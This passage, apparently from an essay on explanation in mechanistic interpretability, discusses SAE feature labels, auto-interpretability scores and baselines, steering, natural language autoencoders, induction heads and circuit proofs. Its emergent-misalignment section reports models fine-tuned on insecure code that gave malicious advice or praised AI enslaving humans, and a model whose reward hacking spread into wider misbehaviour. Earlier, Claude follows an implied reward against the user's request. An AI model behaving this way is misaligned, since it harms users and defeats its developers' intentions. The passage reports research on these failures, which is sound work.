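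Mechanists and unificationists agree most fully when the same kind of mechanism produces many phenomena. The theory of gases satisfies mechanists because it describes how molecules produce pressure, and unificationists because the molecules obey laws that also apply to many other things. The two groups disagree about a mechanism that accounts for only one regularity. Friedman would say we had replaced one unexplained fact with another, whereas a mechanist would say we had learned how something works. The mechanist is right about this case, because someone who knows the mechanism can work out what would happen if a part broke.

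They can also disagree about a broad category whose members have different mechanisms. If the same mechanism makes chatbots both accept false sums and praise poor essays, "sycophantic" will satisfy both sides. If the two behaviors have different mechanisms, the category may still help the teacher predict what chatbots will do, but the developer will have to deal with each behavior separately.

### Studying a network like an organism

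Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Many methods for explaining AI show which parts of an input influenced a particular output, or how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Kästner and Crook think these methods are useful but do not show how the system works as a whole. They recommend breaking an ability down into simpler functions, finding the parts of the system that perform them, and trying to rebuild the ability from what researchers have learned.

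Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to curves, and traced their connections back towards the input. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 weights. Its early neurons respond to simple striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the final ones combine those into complete curves.

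Without this account, "curve detector" would have been a filler term. The neurons might instead have been responding to particular curved objects common in the training images. To test this, the researchers showed the network artificial curves and found that the neurons responded to them whatever their colour and whether they were filled in or not. They then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

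This explains how the network detects curves, but not how it decides that an image shows a dog. Kästner and Crook treat it as evidence that such explanations are possible, and accept that they take a lot of time and money. They argue that even language models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, can be studied in this way, because researchers can look for patterns that recur throughout a network instead of examining every weight. They also expect some findings to carry over from one model to another, which would reduce the work.

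They argue that knowing the mechanism can help people anticipate failures that ordinary testing misses. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which helps explain the mistake and gives people a reason to expect it with other objects and labels.

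## Testing the labels given to features inside language models

Researchers tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by hand, using artificial curves and a replica of the circuit. Nobody can do this for every latent in a large dictionary, so language models both write and test most of the labels. The analyst's "flattery" label probably came from such a process, and how much the label can explain depends on what the process tests.

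### How a latent gets a label and a score

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A program runs a large collection of texts through the network and saves the passages in which the latent is most active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. This becomes the label.
3. Another language model, the judge, uses the label to predict where the latent is active in passages that played no part in writing it.

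The auto-interpretability score measures how accurate the judge's predictions are. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes three versions. In simulation, which takes the most compute, the judge predicts how active the latent is on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the judge only predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge assesses whether the marked tokens fit the label.

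Suppose a judge receives the label "flattery", 10 passages in which the latent is active and 10 in which it is inactive. It answers "active" for 9 of the active passages and 2 of the inactive ones. It is right about 9 + 8 = 17 passages, so its score is 17/20 = 0.85. A judge that guessed at random would score 0.5 on average and would get 17 or more right about once in 780 attempts. But 20 passages are too few for a precise estimate. With many more, the score could plausibly settle anywhere between 0.62 and 0.97.

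A latent is inactive in most text, so on a random sample of passages, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score close to 1 without reading the label. The test therefore uses equal numbers of passages in which the latent is active and passages in which it is inactive.

The choice of active passages also affects the score. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a small experiment posted on a web forum, tested labels for 40 latents from the model Gemma 3. A language model wrote each label from the five passages with the strongest activations, and a judge then applied it to the next ten. The scores were close to chance. One label mentioned Redbubble, a website that prints designs on T-shirts and other products, because the three strongest passages were about selling there, but the ten test passages included one about an Indian bandit.

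The test can be too easy when the silent passages, those that don't activate the latent, are very different from the active ones. If the silent passages are all about tax law and football, the label "flattery" will score well even if the latent activates on any friendly remark. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a label as a hypothesis and recommends testing it on "hard negatives", silent passages that closely resemble active ones. For "flattery", these could include sincere thanks or a polite refusal.

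Even a careful test of one latent can miss a problem called absorption, which *DECODE* (2026) describes. A latent may seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where a different latent activates instead. For example, the "flattery" latent might activate on compliments about cooking, clothes and music, but not on a compliment about an essay.

A label with a high score was written for one set of passages and correctly predicts the latent's activity on others, so it describes a projectible category of inputs. However, the judge makes these predictions from the text, and nobody changes the latent or checks what the network writes. A label could score 1.0 even if the latent had no effect on the chatbot's replies. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that the score cannot distinguish a label for what a latent responds to from a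 label for something that usually accompanies it. The OpenAI researchers who introduced simulation scoring gave the same warning.

### Better baselines than a coin toss

Chen found that 0.5 is often the wrong baseline for these scores, so a score of 0.85 may not be impressive. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for many latents, and it usually cuts each active passage to 17 tokens with the strongest activation in the middle. In tests of 500 latents from GPT-2 small, an early language model, Chen tried answering "yes" whenever the middle (ninth) token was marked, without using the label. This method scored 0.979, while language models given the labels scored 0.838.

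Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the silent passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, still higher than the judges' scores. The judges probably weren't using this shortcut, because they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But since a rule that ignores the label can score 0.979, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that the label is good.

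A more surprising baseline is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones
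- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In many settings the trained and random models received similar scores, while the control stayed near chance. The smallest models showed a visible gap, which narrowed as model size increased.

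An SAE can find a good deal in a network with random weights. The network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so the SAE can learn a latent for that word. In an untrained Pythia model, for example, one latent was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. The control prevents this by giving a word different numbers each time it appears.

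Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. Latents from random models tended to have low entropy, and their labels fitted worse as entropy rose. The trained models also had some high-entropy latents with accurate labels. These latents responded to many different words that fitted a single description.

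This result helps the teacher's analyst judge his "flattery" latent. If the latent is active only on the word "brilliant", a network with random weights could have produced one like it. If it is also active on "a joy to read" and "you have a real gift", but inactive when "brilliant" describes sunshine, it is much better evidence that the chatbot has learned something about praise.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

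Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE has one set of weights that decides when each latent is active and another that holds the latents' directions. They built three baselines, mostly using the language model Gemma 2 2B:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
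- Frozen encoder: the weights that decide when a latent is active are random and never change, although its threshold can.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. Their labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. On a test of how well single latents identify concepts such as positive sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. Another test swaps latents to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The baselines scored 0.73 on it and the trained SAEs 0.72.

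Most of this success belongs to the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction d of length 1 that has a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely, so d can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that r had nothing to do with. Activations in this model have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in such a space typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, ignoring the sign. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal.

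The stricter baselines did worse. On the test of changing facts, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 and the frozen encoder scored 0.63, compared with at least 0.72 for a fully trained SAE. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents had labels that scored above 0.7. So training improves an SAE, but an SAE can get a label score close to the best even when its directions are far from those unrestricted training would have produced.

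Korznikov and colleagues also gave SAEs artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, each of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three types found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the most frequent ones. The fourth found 43 per cent. If real activations are similar, an SAE can reproduce them well and still have no latent for a rare concept.

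### Evidence that the scores measure something

Label scores still have some meaning despite these results, because the judges clearly got useful information from the labels. Chen also tested labels on passages cut at random points, which removes the clue in the middle. On 49 latents, the correlation between a judge's predictions and the actual activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between latents. A different judge's correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The correlations with the right labels are modest, but well above those with shuffled labels.

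Label scores can also distinguish networks designed to differ. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained small language models on children's stories. In one model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block could be active at a time, which encourages each neuron to specialise. The researchers scored 100 neurons per model, using 10 passages in which the neuron was active and 10 in which it was silent.

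| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Dense, with the same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 0.565 |

The comparison with the smallest dense model exaggerates the benefit of sparsity, because that model also has far fewer neurons. With equal numbers of neurons, sparsity still raises the score by 0.2.

This is good evidence for the score but weaker evidence for SAEs, because the labels described the model's own neurons. When the same researchers trained an SAE to recover the directions that these neurons write to, the closest matches had an average similarity of only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

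The researchers who report these problems mostly want to improve SAEs and how they are tested. Heap and colleagues say their results do not show that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is presented as a critique of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs. A high score is a reason to keep a label for further testing, provided the score beats suitable baselines.

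### Suppressing and amplifying a latent

To find out whether a latent affects the chatbot's replies, someone has to suppress or amplify it, as the experimenter did with her direction. In the toy example, amplifying "flattery" by 5 changes (4, 10, 9) to (7, 14, 9). Researchers call such changes steering when they make them to control what a model writes.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and calculated an average label score for each. They then amplified 100 latents from each SAE while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept in the label, whether they followed the instruction, and whether they were fluent. The steering score combined these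 as

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where C, I and F are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a latent that makes the model repeat "brilliant" endlessly gets no credit for expressing praise.

The rank correlation between label scores and steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token (0.54) and had disappeared in those with 520 or more. When Wang and colleagues kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the overall correlation fell to about zero.

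These figures compare whole SAEs, so they do not show how well a single latent's label score predicts its effects. But they give the analyst little reason to expect his latent to affect praise just because its label scores well.

He also chose his latent because it was active when the chatbot praised the essay, which is a poor way to find causes. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used a statistical method to rank latents by how closely their activity was related to correct answers. They gave a language model the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Suppressing the top latent barely changed the probability. Suppressing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so this latent was making the right answer less likely, although its activity had seemed to go with correct answers.

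They chose this example because it was striking, but their broader results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they tried to predict whether suppressing a latent would raise or lower the probability of an answer. Predictions from correlations were right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, which is worse than guessing, probably in part because the method often predicts no change. Predictions from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when an activation changes slightly, were right in 91 to 97 per cent. Anyone with the weights can calculate a gradient with little compute, so the analyst could use gradients to decide which latents to suppress.

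### Labels for causes and labels for effects

A label based on the passages in which a latent is active describes what activates the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* calls this an input-oriented description and contrasts it with an output-oriented one, which describes what the latent contributes to the model's output. To write an output-oriented label, researchers can amplify the latent, see which tokens become more probable, and describe what those tokens have in common.

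The two labels can differ even if both are correct. Other researchers had named one latent mentioned in the forum experiment "say a capital", because the word after its strongest activation was always the name of a capital city. Such a latent might activate on the words "the capital of France is", which don't include the name of a capital.

Suppose the analyst's latent is active when a student pleads for approval, and amplifying it makes words such as "brilliant" more probable. Its input label would be "pleas for approval" and its output label would be "praise". He needs the input label to explain why this student's message activated the latent and the output label to explain how the latent led to praise, and together they give him the beginning of a mechanism.

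An output label also needs testing on new prompts, because amplifying the latent may not make the same words more probable in every prompt. To test the label, a judge can use it to predict the effect of amplifying the latent in prompts that weren't used to write the label.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question: what goes together, what happens when somebody changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. The table applies their distinctions to the essay.

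| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The latent is usually active when the chatbot praises work. | Its activity helps to predict praise. | It helps to produce praise. |
| Suppressing it reduces praise across a set of essays. | Suppressing it has this effect under the tested conditions. | It is the only mechanism for praise, or will have the same effect on new kinds of essay. |
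| With this essay, the chatbot would not have written praise if the latent had been suppressed. | On this occasion, the praise depended on the latent. | Praise for other essays also depends on it. |

On this view, a high auto-interpretability score belongs in the first row. It shows that the label predicts when the latent is active, without showing what the latent does.

Joshi and colleagues think that claims of the third kind are mostly impossible to verify without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for a single reply. The experimenter can give the chatbot the same essay, repeat the random choices used to pick each token, and suppress only the latent. She still has to decide what else to hold fixed. If another part of the network takes over when the latent is suppressed, the praise may continue even though the latent normally produces it.

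A successful intervention also doesn't show that the label is right. Joshi and colleagues say that if adding a direction makes a model more polite, we have found a way to control politeness but haven't shown that the model uses this direction to represent it. The direction may mix several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally use. For example, the experimenter's direction might reduce praise by making all the chatbot's replies gloomy.

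In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. Many used verbs such as "encodes", which some readers take to imply a cause. The researchers call these cases potential gaps because the writers may have meant the words more loosely.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one set of tests shows little about other conditions unless we know why the method worked. They are replying to an argument similar to that of someone who only wants the praise to stop, and so might ignore the label and keep any intervention that works. A developer who suppresses the latent before releasing the chatbot to millions of people will need some reason to expect the same effect on essays she has never seen.

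### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods don't use a fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together to reconstruct activations from text. The first receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads only this text and tries to reconstruct the activation. The reconstructions for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

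In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested a plan to finish with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

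In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions implied a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This is better evidence than the rhyme example, because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

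Such descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other methods.

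Šekrst and Geld explain how a description can be false even when the activation is accurately reconstructed from it. Suppose a description of the chatbot's activation reads "praise for a student's essay; the model wants to please the student". The second network may be able to reconstruct the activation from the first half alone. The second half could then be false without making the reconstruction any worse. In their terms, a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They accept that the edited descriptions changed what Claude did, but point out that the evidence for this came from the intervention, not from the quality of the reconstruction.

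*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result from a similar system that Chalnev built independently. The system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better at sorting them into categories.

Researchers are trying to reduce the false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the describing model using the whole range of activations that would fit a description. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to make fewer false claims and to use activations from several layers and tokens. They tested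 whether descriptions reveal that a hint has misled a model or that the model has made something up. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related method, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations, including the directions of SAE latents. The analyst could ask such a model what his latent represents. If it answered "flattery", he would have a second opinion on the label, but he would still need to test the label.

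### A checklist for the analyst

The analyst claims that the chatbot praised the essay because its "flattery" latent was active. He can test this claim in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

1. **Held-out score.** Have a judge apply the label to passages that played no part in writing it. Include passages where the latent is only weakly active, and silent ones that are easy to mistake for flattery. If the score is low, the label is wrong or too narrow, though the latent may still affect praise.
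2. **Random baseline.** Repeat the test with labels shuffled between latents, and with a rule that ignores the label. If there is enough money, train another SAE on a copy of the network with random weights and score its latents too. The "flattery" label should do clearly better than all of these, and the latent should respond to more than one or two particular words.
3. **Intervention.** Suppress the latent while the chatbot replies to poor essays, then amplify it. Make changes of the same size in random directions for comparison. The amount of praise should change much more with the latent than with the random directions, and the replies should stay fluent and relevant.
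4. **Prediction on new inputs.** Choose essays on other subjects and requests worded in other ways. Before running them, write down which replies will contain praise and how much of it will disappear when the latent is suppressed. Include an essay that quotes a compliment but comes with a request for harsh criticism. If the latent is active there and the chatbot still criticises the essay, the latent's activity alone does not explain the praise.

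## Testing the names given to mechanisms and behaviours of models

The analyst's "flattery" label applies to one latent in one chatbot. Researchers also name things they expect to find in many models, such as a type of component, a pattern of misbehaviour or a way of doing a calculation. Interventions have confirmed some of these names, but when a name correctly explains one thing a model does, researchers can easily stretch it to cover another.

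### What an induction head does

Suppose an essay mentions somebody called Priya Raman, and a page later the text reaches "Priya" again. A language model will probably predict "Raman", even if the name never appeared in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads can do this together. On the sequence A B … A, they work as follows:

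1. At B, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token before it. B's position now carries the information "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer searches for a position that carries "preceded by A", and finds B.
3. The later head copies B forward, which makes B more probable as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues named it after inductive reasoning, in which we expect B to follow A because B has followed A before.

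"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" classifies a head by its behaviour on a string of random tokens that appears twice. During the second copy, an induction head must attend to the token that came next in the first copy and make that token more probable. This criterion involves only random tokens, so it is not circular to say that the model completed "Priya Raman" because of an induction head. If the name is right, the head should also work for any pair of tokens A and B, and so for whole repeated sentences. Because the mechanism needs one head to act before another, standard models with a single layer should lack it.

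One-layer models do not normally show a large improvement in using earlier text during training. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single head could combine information about a token with information about the previous token, one-layer models did show this improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than usual.

Some induction heads do more than the criterion requires. In a model with 40 layers, one head also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in several languages. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type.

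Olsson and colleagues also made the much bolder proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Once induction heads had formed, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token, so a typical correct token was e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as probable there as at the 50th.

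When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of this advantage disappeared. They did no such experiments on their largest models, and called their evidence for those models correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their predictions of artificial token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion weights still did better than chance, though much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

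### What drives learning from examples

Many people use "in-context learning" for a different ability. Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a good model answers "Cairo". "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads or function-vector heads drive in-context learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The output of a function-vector head seems to encode the task itself. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then insert this average while the model reads a prompt with its answers shuffled, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes.

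The two kinds of head are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads on one score included none of the top 2 per cent on the other. But the scores are correlated, so removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that help to encode the task.

At first Yin and Steinhardt did not allow for this, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. When they repeated the experiment but spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

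These results are consistent with the earlier ablations. In the larger models, removing induction heads affected the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues had explained a real phenomenon, but "in-context learning" referred to two abilities, and their evidence was mainly about one.

Researchers pick function-vector heads by their effect on tasks learned from examples, so the claim that these heads drive learning from examples could be circular. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads using 26 tasks and measured how much disabling them hurt performance on 19 others, though four of the 19 were variations on tasks from the original collection. The claim is therefore informative, but it doesn't explain how the heads identify the task.

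Induction heads might nevertheless be needed during training. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that the simpler induction mechanism helps the function-vector mechanism develop. Removing heads from a finished model cannot test this because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it shows that the model needs the head at that point in training, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

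Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, therefore intervened on the training of models with a billion weights. They ignored a model's errors wherever an induction head could have supplied the next token, which was 31.7 per cent of the text. Early in training, an ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy, and the altered model with 13.3 per cent. A control model, for which they ignored errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5 per cent.

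They then tested both models on 34 tasks in which, as with "Cairo", the model has to produce an answer rather than look it up.

| At the end of training | Ordinary model | Copying discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads with an induction score above 80% at any point | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average accuracy when no example in the prompt has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

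The last row suggests that the ordinary model owed some of its success to copying answers that were already in the prompt. Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model, and they still mattered. The accuracies are low, the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, and the altered model still did some copying. The sudden formation of many strong induction heads is evidently not necessary, though a little copying may be.

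Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention, adding short strings of repeated random tokens to the training text. This generally increased induction activity in smaller models but did not reliably improve learning from examples. Among their models with a billion weights, the one trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks. Removing its top induction heads reduced its score by 19.5 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it by 4 per cent. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so heads of both kinds may account for part of the drop.

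A researcher can therefore cite an induction head to explain why a model completes "Priya Raman", but she needs another explanation for "Cairo".

### A name for bad behaviour that spreads

Emergent misalignment is a behaviour that was named before there was any account of its mechanism. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user was not warned about. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

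Suppose someone asks why the model praised tyranny and is told that it is emergently misaligned. If we replace the name with its definition, the answer becomes "because somebody fine-tuned it on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and this spread". That is informative because it rules out other causes, such as a hostile prompt. Comparisons also support it, since fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. But the name does not explain why the effects of narrow training spread. Betley and colleagues acknowledged this and left a full explanation to later work.

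The name still helped other researchers know what to look for. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same pattern by fine-tuning models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Researchers could generalise from known cases to new ones before anyone could say what those cases had in common inside the models.

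Later in 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a cause. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One of the latents that had become more active, which they called "toxic persona", responded to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found something similar in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They used a direction from one misaligned model to suppress misbehaviour in others trained on different data.

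These interventions identify a cause between the training and the behaviour, but they don't explain why training on insecure code strengthens that direction. One hypothesis is that a person who hands over dangerous code without comment is probably malicious, so training a model to write such code also makes it more likely to write other things a malicious character would.

If so, changing what the code implies about its author should change the result. Betley and colleagues had already tested this. They kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the misbehaviour did not spread. An Anthropic team reported a similar result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved much more widely. When the training instructions said that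 cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

The hypothesis has therefore survived tests that it could have failed, whereas the name alone could not have been tested. But the word "persona" implies more than the evidence supports. Amplifying a direction shows that it controls a range of bad behaviour, not that anything in the network resembles a character with a settled personality.

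### Two accounts of the same calculation

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in a row has the same result as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system of this kind a group. Several researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements and output the single equivalent one, then tried to work out how the networks do it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A simpler group, the hours on a clock, shows the idea. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. If each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, a network can combine the two turns and give each possible answer c the score

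2 cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c))

For c = 2, the angle is a full circle and the score is 2, the highest possible. For c = 3, the score is about 1.73. Rearrangements need larger matrices than rotations do, but the steps are the same. The network turns each input into a matrix, multiplies the two, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In one network, two sets of such matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and deleting the rest did not worsen its performance.

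Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and described a different mechanism, in which neurons sort rearrangements into classes. For example, one neuron might be silent when the combined rearrangement moves the second object to fourth place. Otherwise it is active and favours answers that put that object elsewhere. Other neurons do the same for other objects and places.

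Both teams had evidence from interventions, so another experiment of the same kind might not have settled the matter. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, compared accounts by asking how much each one lets us prove about a network's accuracy. Their method, called a compact proof, works as follows:

1. Use the account to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
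2. For each pair of inputs, find a minimum for the lead that the idealised network gives the right answer over every other.
3. Find the most by which the real network's lead could fall short of that.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is greater than the shortfall. The real network must get all of these right.

If the lead is at least 5 and the shortfall at most 3, the real network is certainly right. If the shortfall could be 6, the network may still be right, but the proof cannot guarantee it.

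Running the network on all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any account of how it works, but the computation required grows with the cube of the group's size. Wu and colleagues aimed for proofs that require computation growing only with the square. A good account should yield a guarantee close to the true accuracy with much less computation.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed an average accuracy of 100 per cent. The proof based on classes guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0 per cent, which is true of any network. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply the matrices, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone.

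Their own account combines the two. Each neuron uses matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues said, but these matrices only shuffle a small set of points among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, so each neuron also sorts rearrangements into classes. The new account also describes how the neurons fit together, with one neuron for every pair of points. Proofs based on it took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4 per cent on average.

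That average combines guarantees close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks with guarantees of 0 for the rest. In 45 of the 100 networks, Wu and colleagues found departures from their account, such as missing pairs. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent.

Both earlier classifications were correct for every network examined. A researcher could have correctly identified the type of matrix each neuron uses and the classes it sorts inputs into without knowing why the network gets the right answer.

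The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classes, because turning an informal account into a proof means deciding what to assume wherever the account leaves something unspecified. Wu and colleagues assumed the worst case, and admit that they may have been stricter than necessary. A poor guarantee may reflect such assumptions, so it is only weak evidence against an account, though a good guarantee is strong evidence for one. Wu and colleagues found the opposite weakness in Stander and colleagues' interventions, which still gave results that favoured the account when tried on a network it could not fit.

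### Whether the categories have laws

Hempel would have asked which laws connect these categories to anything else. Induction heads come closest to having one. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of tokens a model reads before induction heads form is roughly

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

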